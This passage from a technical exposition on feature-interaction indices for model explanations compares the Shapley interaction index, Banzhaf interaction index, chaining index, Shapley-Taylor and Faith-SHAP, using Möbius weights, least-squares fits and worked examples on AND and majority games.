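where F_s is a probability distribution for x that may differ from one group size to another. The proof uses the consistency between games of different sizes, together with a classical theorem of Hausdorff's about which sequences of numbers can be the averages of x, x², x³ and so on. Choosing a cardinal-probabilistic index therefore means choosing one distribution for each group size.

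For SII, x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the integral equals t!(n − s − t)!/(n − s + 1)!, the weight in the original definition. For BII, x is always 1/2, so every context has probability 1/2^(n−s). Marichal and Roubens show that for the chaining index, x has the density s·x^(s−1), which increases with x when S has more than one member.

These distributions match the arrival orders behind SII and the chaining index. Suppose that every player arrives at a random moment between 0 and 1, so that each has arrived by moment x with probability x. For SII, S counts as a single player and arrives at a uniformly random moment. The chaining index uses the moment when the last member of S arrives. All s members have arrived by moment x with probability x^s, which gives the density s·x^(s−1). For a pair, the last member arrives at moment 2/3 on average, when most of the other players have usually arrived.

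The extreme distributions are also valid. If x is always 0, the index is the Möbius coefficient, which is the joint effect with no other feature present. If x is always 1, the index is the joint effect with every other feature present. Fujimoto and colleagues call these the internal and external interaction indices.

### Möbius weights

The integral form also makes it easy to rewrite an index in terms of Möbius coefficients. A set R that contains S contributes to the expected derivative of S only when the other r − s members of R are all present, which happens with probability x^(r−s). The index is therefore the sum, over all sets R that contain S, of m(R) times the average of x^(r−s). This average is called the Möbius weight and, unlike the weights on contexts, doesn't depend on n.

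| Index | Distribution of x | Möbius weight | Single feature, pair and triple in the four-feature AND game | Pair in the majority game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Always 0 | 1 if R = S, otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| BII | Always 1/2 | 1/2^(r−s) | 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 | 0 |
| SII | Uniform | 1/(r − s + 1) | 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 | 0 |
| Chaining | Density s·x^(s−1) | s/r | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 | −1/3 |
| External | Always 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | −1 |

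Even the sign of an interaction can depend on the distribution, as the majority game shows. SII and BII assign a pair of features a value of zero, but the chaining index assigns it a negative value because it puts more weight on large x, where the third feature is probably present.

The Möbius weights also shrink at different rates as the AND gets larger. For a pair inside a 20-way AND, the weight is 1/10 in the chaining index, about half that in SII and almost zero in BII. An analyst who suspects that a model depends on very large combinations will therefore hardly see them in BII pair scores.

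Partnership allocation requires a partnership's credit to be a fixed multiple of each member's credit. With Shapley values, this condition gives the weight s/r. In the unanimity game of S, S has credit 1 and each member has a Shapley value of 1/s, so the multiplier is s. In the unanimity game of a larger set R containing S, each member has a Shapley value of 1/r, so S must get s/r. With Banzhaf values, the multiplier is 2^(s−1), and the same steps give 1/2^(r−s), the Möbius weight of BII.

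Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the chaining index is the only cardinal-probabilistic index that satisfies partnership allocation and gives single features credits that add up to the total.

### The Shapley value as a constrained fit

The simplest approximation to a game gives each feature i a fixed amount aᵢ and predicts that a set is worth the sum of its members' amounts. It can't reproduce interactions, but one can choose the amounts to minimize the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ w(T) × (v(T) − Σ aᵢ)², where w(T) determines how much an error on subset T matters.

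In 1988, Charnes and colleagues required the amounts to add up to the value of the full set. With v(∅) = 0, the approximation is then exact for both the empty set and the full set. According to Marichal and Mathonet's *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010), Charnes and colleagues showed that one choice of weights makes the Shapley value the unique solution, and used other choices to define a class of weighted Shapley values.

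To yield the Shapley value, a subset of t of the n features must have a weight of 1 divided by the number of ways to choose t − 1 items from n − 2. With four features, this weight is 1 for subsets of one or three features and 1/2 for subsets of two. With three features, it is 1 for all six subsets other than the empty set and the full set.

Suppose there are three features and the value is the AND of features 1 and 2, so feature 3 is a dummy. By symmetry, features 1 and 2 get the same amount, a. The amounts must sum to 1, so feature 3 gets 1 − 2a. The sum of squared errors is 2a² + 2(1 − 2a)² + 2(1 − a)². It is smallest at a = 1/2, so the amounts are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which are the Shapley values.

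The general argument compares two features at a time. At the best fit, aᵢ − aⱼ is the sum, over every context T without i and j, of v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}), with weight t!(n − t − 2)!/(n − 1)!, where t is the size of T. The Shapley values of i and j differ by the same amount, because adding the Shapley weights for contexts of sizes t and t + 1 gives this weight. If all the differences agree and the totals agree, each aᵢ must equal the Shapley value of i.

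### Fitting polynomials with equal weights

Hammer and Holzman (1992) dropped the constraint and allowed interactions. They approximated a game by a polynomial of degree ℓ, with a constant and a coefficient for each group of up to ℓ features. Its prediction for a set T is the constant plus the coefficients of all the groups inside T. They weighted errors on all 2^n subsets equally and solved the problem for ℓ = 1 and ℓ = 2. In 2000, Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens solved it for every ℓ in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*.

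The four-feature AND game is easier to analyze when each feature is coded as zᵢ = 1 if present and zᵢ = −1 if absent. Its output is then the product of the four factors (1 + zᵢ)/2, which expands to 1/16 times the sum of sixteen terms. These terms are 1 and the product of the z's for each of the fifteen non-empty groups of features.

These terms are uncorrelated across the sixteen subsets. If we multiply the terms for two different groups, any feature in both groups contributes a factor of 1, leaving a product over the features that belong to exactly one of the groups. This product equals 1 on half of the subsets and −1 on the other half, so it sums to zero. Removing some terms therefore doesn't change the best coefficients for the others, so the best polynomial of degree 2 keeps the constant, the four single terms and the six pair terms, each with coefficient 1/16.

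To return to the usual coding, where xᵢ is 1 for a present feature and 0 for an absent one, replace each zᵢ with 2xᵢ − 1. A pair term zᵢzⱼ becomes 4xᵢxⱼ − 2xᵢ − 2xⱼ + 1. Collecting the terms gives:

- constant: (1 − 4 + 6)/16 = 3/16
- each feature: (2 − 3 × 2)/16 = −1/4
- each pair: 4/16 = 1/4

The polynomial predicts 3/16 for the empty set, −1/16 for every set of one or two features, 3/16 for sets of three and 11/16 for the full set. The true outputs are 1 for the full set and 0 for every smaller set. The same method gives the polynomials of other degrees.

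| Maximum order | Constant | Each feature | Each pair | Each triple | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3/16 | 1/8 | – | – | 4/15 |
| 2 | 3/16 | −1/4 | 1/4 | – | 10/15 |
| 3 | −1/16 | 1/8 | −1/4 | 1/2 | 14/15 |

In each row, the coefficient for the largest groups equals their BII, which is 1/8 for a single feature, 1/4 for a pair and 1/2 for a triple. The lower-order coefficients don't generally equal BII, and they change with the maximum order. For example, a pair's coefficient goes from 1/4 to −1/4 when triples are added to the explanation.

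The coding with 1 and −1 explains this pattern for any game. In that coding, the coefficient of a group S is always BII(S)/2^s, whatever the maximum order. Returning to 0 and 1 spreads each group's term over its subgroups, so the coefficient of S becomes

a_ℓ(S) = Σ (−1/2)^(j−s) × BII(J), summed over all J that contain S and have size j ≤ ℓ.

If S already has the maximum size, the only term is its own BII. For a single feature in the AND game with ℓ = 2, the sum is 1/8 − 3 × 1/2 × 1/4 = −1/4. In terms of Möbius coefficients, Grabisch and colleagues obtain

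a_ℓ(S) = m(S) + (−1)^(ℓ−s) Σ C(r − s − 1, ℓ − s) × (1/2)^(r−s) × m(R),

where the sum runs over all R that contain S and have more than ℓ members, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A game without interactions larger than ℓ keeps its own Möbius coefficients, and the polynomial reproduces it exactly. Each larger interaction changes the coefficients of its subgroups, with a sign that alternates with their size. Tsai and colleagues later derived these coefficients from axioms and named them Faith-Banzhaf.

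### Interpreting the negative coefficient

Adding a feature never lowers the output of the AND game, yet the polynomial of degree 2 gives each feature a coefficient of −1/4. The lower-order coefficients therefore violate the monotonicity axiom and don't form a cardinal-probabilistic index.

Adding a feature to a set of t others changes the polynomial's predicted output by −1/4 + t/4. This change averages 1/8 over all eight contexts, which is the feature's Banzhaf value, so the features are not harmful overall in the polynomial. The coefficient −1/4 is only the predicted effect of adding a feature to the empty set. Anyone who reads the coefficients as a list of credits will probably be misled, though the distinction doesn't matter when the whole polynomial is used to predict outputs. The credits also don't add up to the output, since 4 × (−1/4) + 6 × 1/4 = 1/2.

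A smaller fit avoids negative coefficients in this example. Marichal and Mathonet (2014), in *Influence and Interaction Indexes for Pseudo-Boolean Functions*, approximate the game using only the features in S and their subgroups. For features 1 and 2 in the AND game, the best approximation is the average output for each combination of the two, which is 1/4 when both are present and 0 otherwise. The pair therefore has coefficient 1/4 and the single features have coefficient 0. In every game, the coefficient of S in this smaller fit is its BII.

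The same fit also gives the total effect of a group S, which is the prediction with all of S present minus the prediction with none of it. In the two-feature OR game, where the features duplicate each other, this total effect is 1 while the BII is −1.

The 2010 paper by Marichal and Mathonet gives a way to measure how much an approximation misses. When all subsets have equal weight, the share of the game's variance that belongs to a group S is (BII(S)/2^s)² divided by the variance of v over all subsets. In the four-feature AND game, every non-empty group has a share of 1/15. The four single features and six pairs therefore explain two thirds of the variance, and no choice of coefficients for them could explain more. This measure is the quantity in this comparison most worth reporting next to a list of credits, because the credits alone don't show how much the approximation leaves out.

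### Fits over partial ratings

In decision problems with several criteria, an option has a rating between 0 and 1 on each criterion, with 0 corresponding to absent and 1 to present. A common way to score options replaces each product in the polynomial with a minimum, so that two criteria contribute m({1, 2}) × min(x₁, x₂) instead of m({1, 2}) × x₁x₂. Marichal and Mathonet (2007), in *Approximations of Lovász extensions and their induced interaction index*, fit simpler formulas of this type over the whole cube of ratings, weighting every point equally.

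The coefficients for the largest groups again form a cardinal-probabilistic index. Its distribution of x has a density proportional to x^s (1 − x)^s, which is highest at 1/2 but still gives some weight to the extremes. In the four-feature AND game, a single feature gets 1/5 and a pair gets 2/7, both between the BII and SII values. The index therefore depends on the points at which the approximation has to be accurate, even if all those points have equal weight.

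### The weighted Banzhaf index

Equal weight on every subset is the same as including each feature with probability 1/2. In their 2010 paper, Marichal and Mathonet let each feature i have its own probability pᵢ, strictly between 0 and 1, and keep the assumption of independence. The weight of a subset T in the fit is then the probability that exactly the features in T are present:

w(T) = (product of pᵢ over i in T) × (product of 1 − pᵢ over i outside T).

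The weighted Banzhaf index of S is the coefficient of S in the best polynomial approximation of degree s under these weights. It is also the expected discrete derivative of S when the other features are present with their chosen probabilities. Its Möbius weight for a set R is the product of pᵢ over the members of R outside S. If every pᵢ is 1/2, the index reduces to BII. It treats features symmetrically only if all the probabilities are equal.

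In the majority game, the index of features 1 and 2 is 1 − 2p₃, so its sign depends on whether feature 3 is more likely to be present or absent.

The general coefficient formula still applies, with (1/2)^(r−s) replaced by the product of pᵢ over the members of R outside S. For the four-feature AND game with a common probability p and ℓ = 2, the constant is 3p⁴, the coefficient of each feature is −2p³ and that of each pair is p². At p = 0.9, these are about 1.97, −1.46 and 0.81.

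Despite those extreme numbers, the polynomial fits very well where most of the weight is. It predicts 0.996 for the full set, which has weight 0.656 and a true value of 1, and 0.024 for each set of three, which has weight 0.073 and a true value of 0. For the empty set, which has a weight of only 0.0001, it predicts 1.97 instead of 0. A high p is sensible if the model produces meaningful outputs only when most of its input is intact, which is also a concern in later uses of the index on models that match images with text. It is a poor choice if the explanation must also describe how the model behaves when most of the input is missing.

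An analyst who doesn't know which probabilities to choose could average over all of them. Marichal and Mathonet show that this average is SII if all features share one unknown probability, uniform between 0 and 1, and BII if each feature has its own, independent of the others. A shared probability spreads the weight evenly over context sizes, whereas separate probabilities tend to concentrate it on middle sizes because high and low values offset each other.

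## The Shapley-Taylor index, 2019 to 2020

SII, BII and the coefficients of best-fitting polynomials do not generally add up to the prediction when groups of features get credit as well as single features. In 2019, Kedar Dhamdhere, Mukund Sundararajan and Ashish Agarwal of Google proposed an index whose values do add up to the prediction, at any maximum order ℓ. *A New Interaction Index inspired by the Taylor Series* (Agarwal, 2019) describes it as an index for players in cooperative games. The full paper, published at a machine-learning conference in 2020, uses it to explain individual predictions.

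Dhamdhere and colleagues wanted to find the best explanation of a given order. At order 2, an explanation gives one credit to each feature and one to each pair, and the credits add up to v(N) − v(∅). They were interested in tasks where a model has to combine features. A sentiment model has to treat "not" and "good" as a combination, so the pair should get its own credit. They write that if it doesn't, the network needs fixing. Similarly, a model that answers questions about a passage has to match words in the question with words in the passage.

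### Credit by order of arrival

As with the Shapley value, the features arrive one at a time, and all n! orders are equally likely. In any one order, the credit of a group S depends on its size:

- If S has fewer than ℓ members, it gets Δ(S; ∅), its discrete derivative in the empty context, regardless of the order.
- If S has exactly ℓ members, it gets Δ(S; T), where T is the set of features that arrive before every member of S.

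The Shapley-Taylor index is the average of these credits over all orders. At ℓ = 1 only the second rule applies, and the index is the Shapley value.

For a group S of size ℓ, the Shapley-Taylor index takes as context the other features present when the first member of S arrives. The chaining index is its mirror image and uses those present when the last member arrives. If every feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, the first member of a pair arrives at time 1/3 on average, so relatively few other features are usually present by then.

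The weight of a context T for a group of size ℓ is the probability that exactly the features in T come before the whole group. The t features in T can fill the first t positions in t! orders. The next position must go to one of the ℓ members of S, and the remaining n − t − 1 features can follow in any order. This makes t! × ℓ × (n − t − 1)! favourable orders out of n!, so

I(S) = (ℓ/n) Σ Δ(S; T) / C(n − 1, t), summed over all T that leave out S,

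where C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t items from n − 1.

For a pair in a game with four features, Shapley-Taylor gives the empty context a weight of 1/2 and each of the other three contexts 1/6. SII gives 1/3 each to the empty context and the full one, which contains both other features. With 20 features, Shapley-Taylor gives the empty context 1/10 and the full context 1/190, while SII gives each of them 1/19.

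Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, break the total down by context size and get the same pair weights. They start from the average effect of feature i in contexts of m other features. When m grows by one, this effect changes by the average joint effect of i and the added feature. A joint effect in contexts of size k therefore contributes to the feature's effect at every context size above k. The Shapley value averages over all sizes from 0 to n − 1, so it counts joint effects in small contexts more often than those in large ones. For a pair, the total weight on each context size falls linearly as the size increases. With four features, the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for sizes 0, 1 and 2.

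Shapley-Taylor credits can therefore be converted into Shapley values. At order 2, a feature's Shapley value is its own credit plus half the credit of each pair it belongs to. At higher orders, it is the feature's own credit plus an equal member's share of the credit of each group it belongs to.

In the four-feature AND game at order 2, a single feature adds nothing to the empty set, so its credit is 0. A pair has a joint effect of 1 only if the other two features have already arrived, which happens with probability 1/6, so each of the six pairs gets 1/6. In the equation 4a + 6b = 1, where a is the credit of a feature and b that of a pair, Shapley-Taylor therefore sets a = 0 and b = 1/6. At other orders too, all the credit goes to the largest groups allowed.

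| Maximum order | Each feature | Each pair | Each triple | Full set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/6 | – | – | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | – | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### The interaction distribution axiom

Linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency do not determine how credit is split between single features and pairs. Dhamdhere and colleagues add a fifth axiom, interaction distribution, to settle this. For any constant multiple of the unanimity game of a set R, it requires that every proper subset of R with fewer than ℓ members get zero credit, where ℓ is the maximum group size. Credit for a pure interaction can therefore go to groups too small to contain it only if they have ℓ members.

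The proof that only one index satisfies all five axioms begins with the unanimity game of R, where R has r members.

1. Features outside R are dummies that add nothing, so any group containing one gets zero. Only subsets of R can get credit.
2. If r is less than ℓ, every proper subset of R has fewer than ℓ members and gets zero. Only R itself is left, and efficiency gives it the full unit.
3. If r is at least ℓ, all groups with fewer than ℓ members get zero. The remaining candidates are the C(r, ℓ) subsets of R with exactly ℓ members. By symmetry they get equal credit, and by efficiency the credits add up to 1, so each gets 1/C(r, ℓ).

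Linearity then determines the credits for all other games. For a group S of size ℓ, the Möbius weight of a set R of size r containing S is therefore 1/C(r, ℓ). If S is smaller, the weight is 1 for S itself and 0 for every larger set.

The random-order definition meets all these requirements, of which efficiency is the least obvious. In the unanimity game of R, with r at least ℓ, the last ℓ members of R to arrive in any given order form a group with a joint effect of 1, because the rest of R came before them. Every other group of size ℓ has a joint effect of zero, because it contains a dummy or because some member of R is missing from both the group and its context. Exactly one group therefore gets a credit of 1 in each order, so the credits sum to the game's total value even before averaging over orders.

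Efficiency therefore doesn't depend on the orders being equally likely. Gevaert and Saeys show this for single features, whose credits add up to the total under any probability distribution over orders. For example, an analyst could give more weight to orders in which causes come before their effects. This would sacrifice symmetry, but the credits would still add up to the total.

Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that the axiom is a choice, and they sketch another way to divide the unit, by applying the Shapley value twice. In the four-feature AND game, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 1/4 if all four features are available and 0 if any is missing. This is itself an AND game, worth 1/4, so applying the Shapley value again gives each of the four features 1/16. Feature 1 keeps its own 1/16, and the other three shares go to its pairs with features 2, 3 and 4. Each pair gets 1/16 from each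 of its two members, or 1/8 in total, so the four features and six pairs sum to 4/16 + 6/8 = 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe this as equal credit for features and pairs, which is correct if {1, 2} and {2, 1} count separately. They left open which axiom would lead to this split.

### A Taylor series with a remainder

The "Taylor" in the index's name refers to the Taylor series, which expresses a function's value at one point in terms of its derivatives at another. Here the expansion starts at the empty set and gives the value of the full set.

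In Owen's multilinear extension, let every feature be present with the same probability, x. The expected value of the game is then a polynomial in one variable,

h(x) = Σ m(R) x^r, summed over all sets R,

with h(0) = v(∅) and h(1) = v(N). Expanding h around 0 up to degree ℓ − 1 and evaluating it at 1 gives

v(N) − v(∅) = h′(0) + h″(0)/2! + … + h^(ℓ−1)(0)/(ℓ − 1)! + remainder.

The term of degree j is the sum of the Möbius coefficients of all groups of size j. These coefficients are exactly the Shapley-Taylor credits of groups smaller than ℓ. The remainder contains everything else, and it can be written as a sum over groups of size ℓ:

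remainder = Σ ∫ ℓ(1 − x)^(ℓ−1) × (expected derivative of S when the other features are present with probability x) dx, from 0 to 1.

A group's Shapley-Taylor credit is its part of the remainder. The factor ℓ(1 − x)^(ℓ−1) is also the probability density of the time x when the first of ℓ members arrives, so the index fits the integral form of Fujimoto and colleagues. For groups smaller than ℓ, the distribution of x is concentrated at 0. The weights on contexts are never negative, unlike some lower-order coefficients in polynomial fits.

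The three-feature majority game has h(x) = 3x² − 2x³. At order 2, the expansion stops after the linear term, which is zero, so the remainder is the entire output of 1 and each of the three pairs gets 1/3. At order 3, the expansion also includes 3x², so each pair gets 1 and the triple gets the remainder of −2. In general, raising the order changes a group's credit only once, when the order first exceeds the group's size.

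Dhamdhere and colleagues also asked whether a Taylor series could define interactions directly for models with continuous inputs, by integrating second derivatives along a path from the baseline. They had no axiom that would make such a method unique, and they noted that second derivatives may not be well defined for networks built from ReLUs, a common piecewise-linear unit.

### Comparisons with SII

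Dhamdhere and colleagues compare their index with SII on two functions. The first is a linear model with one three-way product,

F = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c x₁x₂x₃,

where each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. They expect each feature to get 1 and the three pairs to divide c equally. Shapley-Taylor at order 2 gives exactly this, with c/3 for each pair. SII gives each pair c/2, so the pairs together get 3c/2. When a model has no interactions among more than two features, the two indices give pairs the same credit.

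To compare the single features as well, they subtract half of each pair's SII from the Shapley values of its members, which makes the credits add up. Each feature has a Shapley value of 1 + c/3, and subtracting half the SII of each of its two pairs leaves 1 − c/6. That credit is negative when c is greater than 6, even though every feature always raises the output. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

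The example is a fair objection to using SII to divide up a prediction, but a weaker objection to using it to measure interaction. Two features have a joint effect of 0 when the third is absent and c when it is present, so c/2 is a reasonable average. The negative main effects come from the subtraction, not from SII itself.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also point out that the inflation has no simple correction. The right divisor depends on the size of the interaction (n/2 for an AND of n features), and a real model may contain interactions of many sizes.

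The second function is the majority game, worth 1 when at least half of the n features are present. With more than two features, Shapley-Taylor at order 2 assigns zero to single features and 2/(n(n − 1)) to each pair, while SII assigns zero to every pair. Dhamdhere and colleagues find SII's zero unexpected, because a majority in the three-feature game requires at least two features.

SII gives zero because the joint effects of +1 and −1 cancel. Shapley-Taylor gives more weight to smaller contexts, where the effect is +1, so with three features the pair gets 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The sign of this value, like that of the chaining index's −1/3, depends on which contexts the index weights more heavily.

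They also object that in the majority game, the SII scores, added up over all groups, grow without limit as the number of features rises and alternate in sign. But the −2 they object to for the triple in the three-feature game is also the triple's Shapley-Taylor credit at order 3. In the four-feature version, where two features are enough, Shapley-Taylor at order 4 gives 1 to each pair, −2 to each triple and 3 to the full set. Efficiency guarantees that these credits add up to 1, but not that each looks like a sensible share of 1. The practical advantage of Shapley-Taylor is that an analyst can stop at pairs and the credits still add up to the total.

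### Three applications

The 2020 paper is mainly theoretical, and its three applications illustrate the index on models that are small by today's standards. The first uses a convolutional network that rates the sentiment of movie reviews. Dhamdhere and colleagues computed pair credits for a hundred test sentences and picked out interesting examples. They reported each credit as a fraction of the total change in the model's score.

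| Sentence, in part | Credit of the pair | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "won't be disappointed" | 0.778 | Negation |
| "both inspiring and pure joy" | 0.1 | "Both" intensifies "inspiring" |
| "A crisp psychological drama" | 0.48 | "Crisp" counts for more at the start of a review |
| "three excellent principal singers" | −0.224 | The interaction has the opposite sign to the words' own effects |
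| "make a terrific effort" | −0.545 | The model discounts praise in the third person |

The negation example is convincing. *Joint Shapley values* (2021), which introduces another index whose credits add up at a chosen order, also finds negation in the words "won't" and "disappointed". The last interpretation is much more speculative. Dhamdhere and colleagues reason that reviews are usually written in the first person, but they don't report testing whether grammatical person makes the difference.

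The second model is a random forest, an average of many decision trees, that predicts house prices in Boston from 13 features. They trained it on 385 of the 506 cases and replaced missing features with their training means. Most of the influential pairs were substitutes. For example, when the predicted price was below average, the single features had negative credits and the pairs had positive ones. They suspect this happens because the features are correlated and share some information. The sentence about the singers has the same pattern of opposite signs, but there they call it complementarity.

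The third model, QANet, answers questions by selecting a span of text from a passage. Earlier work had examined whether such models ignore important words in the question. Pair credits could also show which passage words the model matched with those words. In one example, "percentage" in the question interacted with "percent" in the passage, and in another, the two occurrences of "total touchdowns" interacted.

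The inputs to the two text models had too many words for an exact calculation over all subsets, so Dhamdhere and colleagues computed interactions only among the most influential words. They chose these words with Integrated Gradients, a method that credits single features by adding up gradients between the baseline and the input. A shortlist based on single-feature credits could leave out both features of an exclusive OR.

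### Reliance on the empty context

Most of the criticism of Shapley-Taylor concerns groups smaller than ℓ. At any order above 1, the credit of a single feature is v({i}) − v(∅), the effect of adding it to an input with every other feature missing. Tsai and colleagues object that this credit ignores all the other contexts that a Shapley value takes into account. They argue that the axiom favours the largest groups so heavily that the credits at every level become less faithful to the model. *SHAP-IQ* (2023), a later paper on estimating interaction indices, also notes that the axiom favours the largest groups.

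Shapley-Taylor can lose a lot of information about a game. For example, three games with four features are worth 1 when at least two, at least three or all four features are present, and 0 otherwise. At order 2, Shapley-Taylor gives all three the same explanation, with 0 for each feature and 1/6 for each pair. Each feature gets 0 because it is worth nothing alone, and symmetry and efficiency then require the six pairs to split the total value of 1 equally. The values of sets of two and three features therefore don't affect the result in these games. BII, together with the Banzhaf values of the single features, distinguishes all three games, while SII distinguishes only the last from the other two. Tsai and colleagues construct an 11-feature game in which all the Shapley-Taylor credits are zero, although many subsets have substantial value.

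The empty context is also where the baseline matters most. Suppose a model multiplies two features and the input to explain has both equal to 1. With a baseline of 0, Shapley-Taylor at order 2 gives each single feature 0 and the pair 1. With a baseline of 1/2, v(∅) is 1/4 and each feature alone raises the output to 1/2, so each feature gets 1/4 and the pair also gets 1/4. The Shapley values change less, from 1/2 to 3/8 each. The pair's credit changes under any of the indices, because a pair has only one context in a two-feature game. Shapley-Taylor also computes each single feature's credit in only one context, the empty one, so that credit is equally exposed to the baseline.

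This is a particular problem for text and images. A word's credit depends on the model's output for that word surrounded by blanks, an input that may be unlike anything in its training data. But for tabular data with a meaningful reference point, such as a patient's state before treatment, the effect of changing one feature from the baseline may be what the analyst wants to know.

Dhamdhere and colleagues defend their choice on the grounds that the credit of a group smaller than ℓ should reflect only interactions of exactly that size. Groups of size ℓ then have to absorb all larger interactions. Dhamdhere and colleagues concede that this is "reductive", but argue that some such loss is unavoidable if a short explanation must add up to the whole prediction. They also argue that the Shapley value has the same problem in a more extreme form, because single features absorb every interaction.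 Raising ℓ reduces the loss but requires more computation and makes the explanation longer.

That argument justifies a loss somewhere, but not where the Shapley-Taylor index puts it. Efficiency requires the credits to include the larger interactions, and the interaction distribution axiom assigns all of these to groups of the maximum size. The double Shapley split also satisfies efficiency, but lets single features keep part of the credit. Raising the maximum order does not increase a single feature's credit, which is v({i}) − v(∅) at both order 2 and order 10.

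## Faith-SHAP and Faith-Banzhaf, 2022 to 2023

An extra axiom about which groups get credit for large interactions makes the Shapley-Taylor index unique. Tsai and colleagues also wanted credits that add up to the prediction, but they tried to avoid such an axiom. They started from the constrained least-squares fit that Charnes and colleagues used to derive the Shapley value in 1988, and extended it from single features to groups. They released the resulting index, Faith-SHAP, as a preprint in 2022 and published it in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2023.

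### Credits that predict the value of every set

An explanation of order ℓ has one credit E(L) for each group L of up to ℓ features, plus a constant, which counts as the credit of the empty set. Tsai and colleagues ask that for every set S, the credits of the groups inside S add up to roughly the value of S:

v(S) ≈ Σ E(L), summed over all L inside S with at most ℓ members.

An exact match is usually impossible. With four features and ℓ = 2, there are 11 credits to reproduce 16 values. The credits therefore minimize a weighted sum of squared errors,

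Σ μ(S) × (v(S) − Σ E(L))², summed over all sets S,

where μ(S) is the weight of an error on S. This is the polynomial fit that Hammer and Holzman solved with equal weights, except that the weights are now open. Tsai and colleagues call any rule that comes from such a fit a Faith-Interaction index, or a faithful index for short.

The empty set and the full set may have infinite weight, in which case the polynomial must match the game exactly on those sets. All other weights must be finite, because requiring exact matches on many sets may leave no solution. They must also be positive, because with zero weights several polynomials could fit equally well. If the game has no interactions larger than ℓ, the fit is perfect and every faithful index returns the Möbius coefficients. The weights therefore affect only how the index handles interactions larger than ℓ, which get no credit of their own.

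### Weights that satisfy linearity, symmetry and dummy

Every faithful index satisfies linearity, because the solution of a least-squares problem is a linear function of the values it fits. This remains true when the polynomial has to match the game's values on the empty and full sets exactly.

Symmetry holds if and only if μ(S) depends only on the size of S. If it does, swapping two interchangeable features leaves the problem unchanged, and since the problem has only one solution, the two must get the same credits. For the converse, Tsai and colleagues use the AND game of all n features at order n − 1, where the polynomial is one term short of a perfect fit. The best polynomial's error on each set of finite weight is then inversely proportional to that weight. With four features and equal weights, for example, the error is 1/16 on all 16 sets, alternately too high and too low as the sets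 grow. If two sets of the same size had different weights, their errors would differ, but symmetric credits give sets of the same size equal errors in this game.

The dummy axiom is more demanding. Tsai and colleagues show that it holds when the weights correspond to each feature being present or absent independently, with its own probability, as in Marichal and Mathonet's weighted Banzhaf index. The best fit for the other features is then the same whether the dummy is present or absent, so groups containing the dummy get zero.

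Other weights can break the axiom. Suppose there are three features, the value is 1 when features 1 and 2 are both present and 0 otherwise, and an explanation of order 1 must have credits that add up to 1. If sets of one and two features have the same weight, the credits are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Doubling the weight of the single-feature sets changes the credits to 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, so feature 3 gets credit although it has no effect on the value.

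### Two free parameters

Suppose all weights are finite and sum to 1. Let a be the total weight of the sets that contain a given feature, and b the total weight of those that contain a given pair. Tsai and colleagues prove that if the index satisfies the linearity, symmetry and dummy axioms, a and b determine the weight of every set. With 20 features, symmetry alone would leave 20 free parameters after scaling, and the dummy axiom reduces them to two.

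The proof needs only explanations of order 1, because the same weights have to serve every maximum order. In the unanimity game of r features, any feature outside the group must get zero. Write W(r) for the total weight of the sets that contain r given features. The zero credit then implies

W(r + 1)/W(r) = (a(a − b) + r(b − a²)) / ((a − b) + r(b − a²)).

Given W(1) = a and W(2) = b, this equation gives W(3), then W(4), and so on. We then get the weight of each set by adding and subtracting these totals.

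When b is larger than a², the weight of a set is the probability of drawing exactly that set in a two-step random process. The first step draws a probability x from a beta distribution, a two-parameter family of distributions between 0 and 1, and the second includes each feature independently with probability x. The average of x is a, and the average of x² is b. When b equals a², x is constant, and the fit is the weighted Banzhaf fit with one probability for all features. Equal weights correspond to a = 1/2 and b = 1/4. Values of b below a² can also give positive weights, but only up to some number of features.

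An analyst can use the two parameters to choose which inputs the explanation should describe best. An image model may behave sensibly only when most of the picture is present, so for images Tsai and colleagues suggest giving the full set 10 times the weight of a set missing one feature, and giving that set 9 times the weight of a set missing two. These two ratios determine all the weights and work for up to 100 features.

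### Efficiency and the one remaining index

Efficiency holds if and only if the empty set and the full set both have infinite weight. It requires the polynomial to match the game exactly on both sets, because the constant must equal v(∅) and the sum of all the credits, including the constant, is the polynomial's value on the full set. Infinite weights guarantee both matches, but finite weights don't. In the AND game at order n − 1, for example, the best polynomial differs from the game on every set with finite weight, however large the weight.

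That leaves the weights of the sets in between, and order 1 is again enough to find them. At order 1 the four axioms allow only the Shapley value. Comparing two features at a time, as in the 1988 fit, shows that the best fit gives the Shapley value in every game only if a set of size s has a weight proportional to (s − 1)!(n − s − 1)!. These are the weights of Charnes and colleagues, which Tsai and colleagues write as

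μ(S) ∝ (n − 1) / (C(n, s) × s × (n − s)), for s from 1 to n − 1,

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of size s.

Only one set of weights is left, so there can be at most one index. Tsai and colleagues then check that these weights also satisfy the dummy axiom at higher orders. Removing a dummy from the game merges each set without the dummy with the set that adds it, and the sum of their two weights is proportional to the weight that the formula gives in the smaller game. The best fit to the smaller game is therefore also the best fit to the full game, with zero credit for every group that contains the dummy.

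These weights are also a limiting case of the beta family. As both parameters of the beta distribution approach zero, x is almost always close to 0 or 1, and the weights on the empty and full sets grow without bound relative to the others.

With four features, the formula gives a weight of 1/4 to each set of one or three features and 1/8 to each set of two. With 20 features, the sets of size 1 have a total weight of 1, as do the sets of size 19, while the 184,756 sets of size 10 have a total weight of 0.19. Faith-SHAP therefore gives more weight to nearly empty and nearly complete inputs than to half-complete ones.

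### The Faith-SHAP formulas

For a group S of size s, the Faith-SHAP credit in terms of Möbius coefficients is

E(S) = m(S) + (−1)^(ℓ−s) × s/(ℓ + s) × C(ℓ, s) × Σ C(r − 1, ℓ)/C(r + ℓ − 1, ℓ + s) × m(R),

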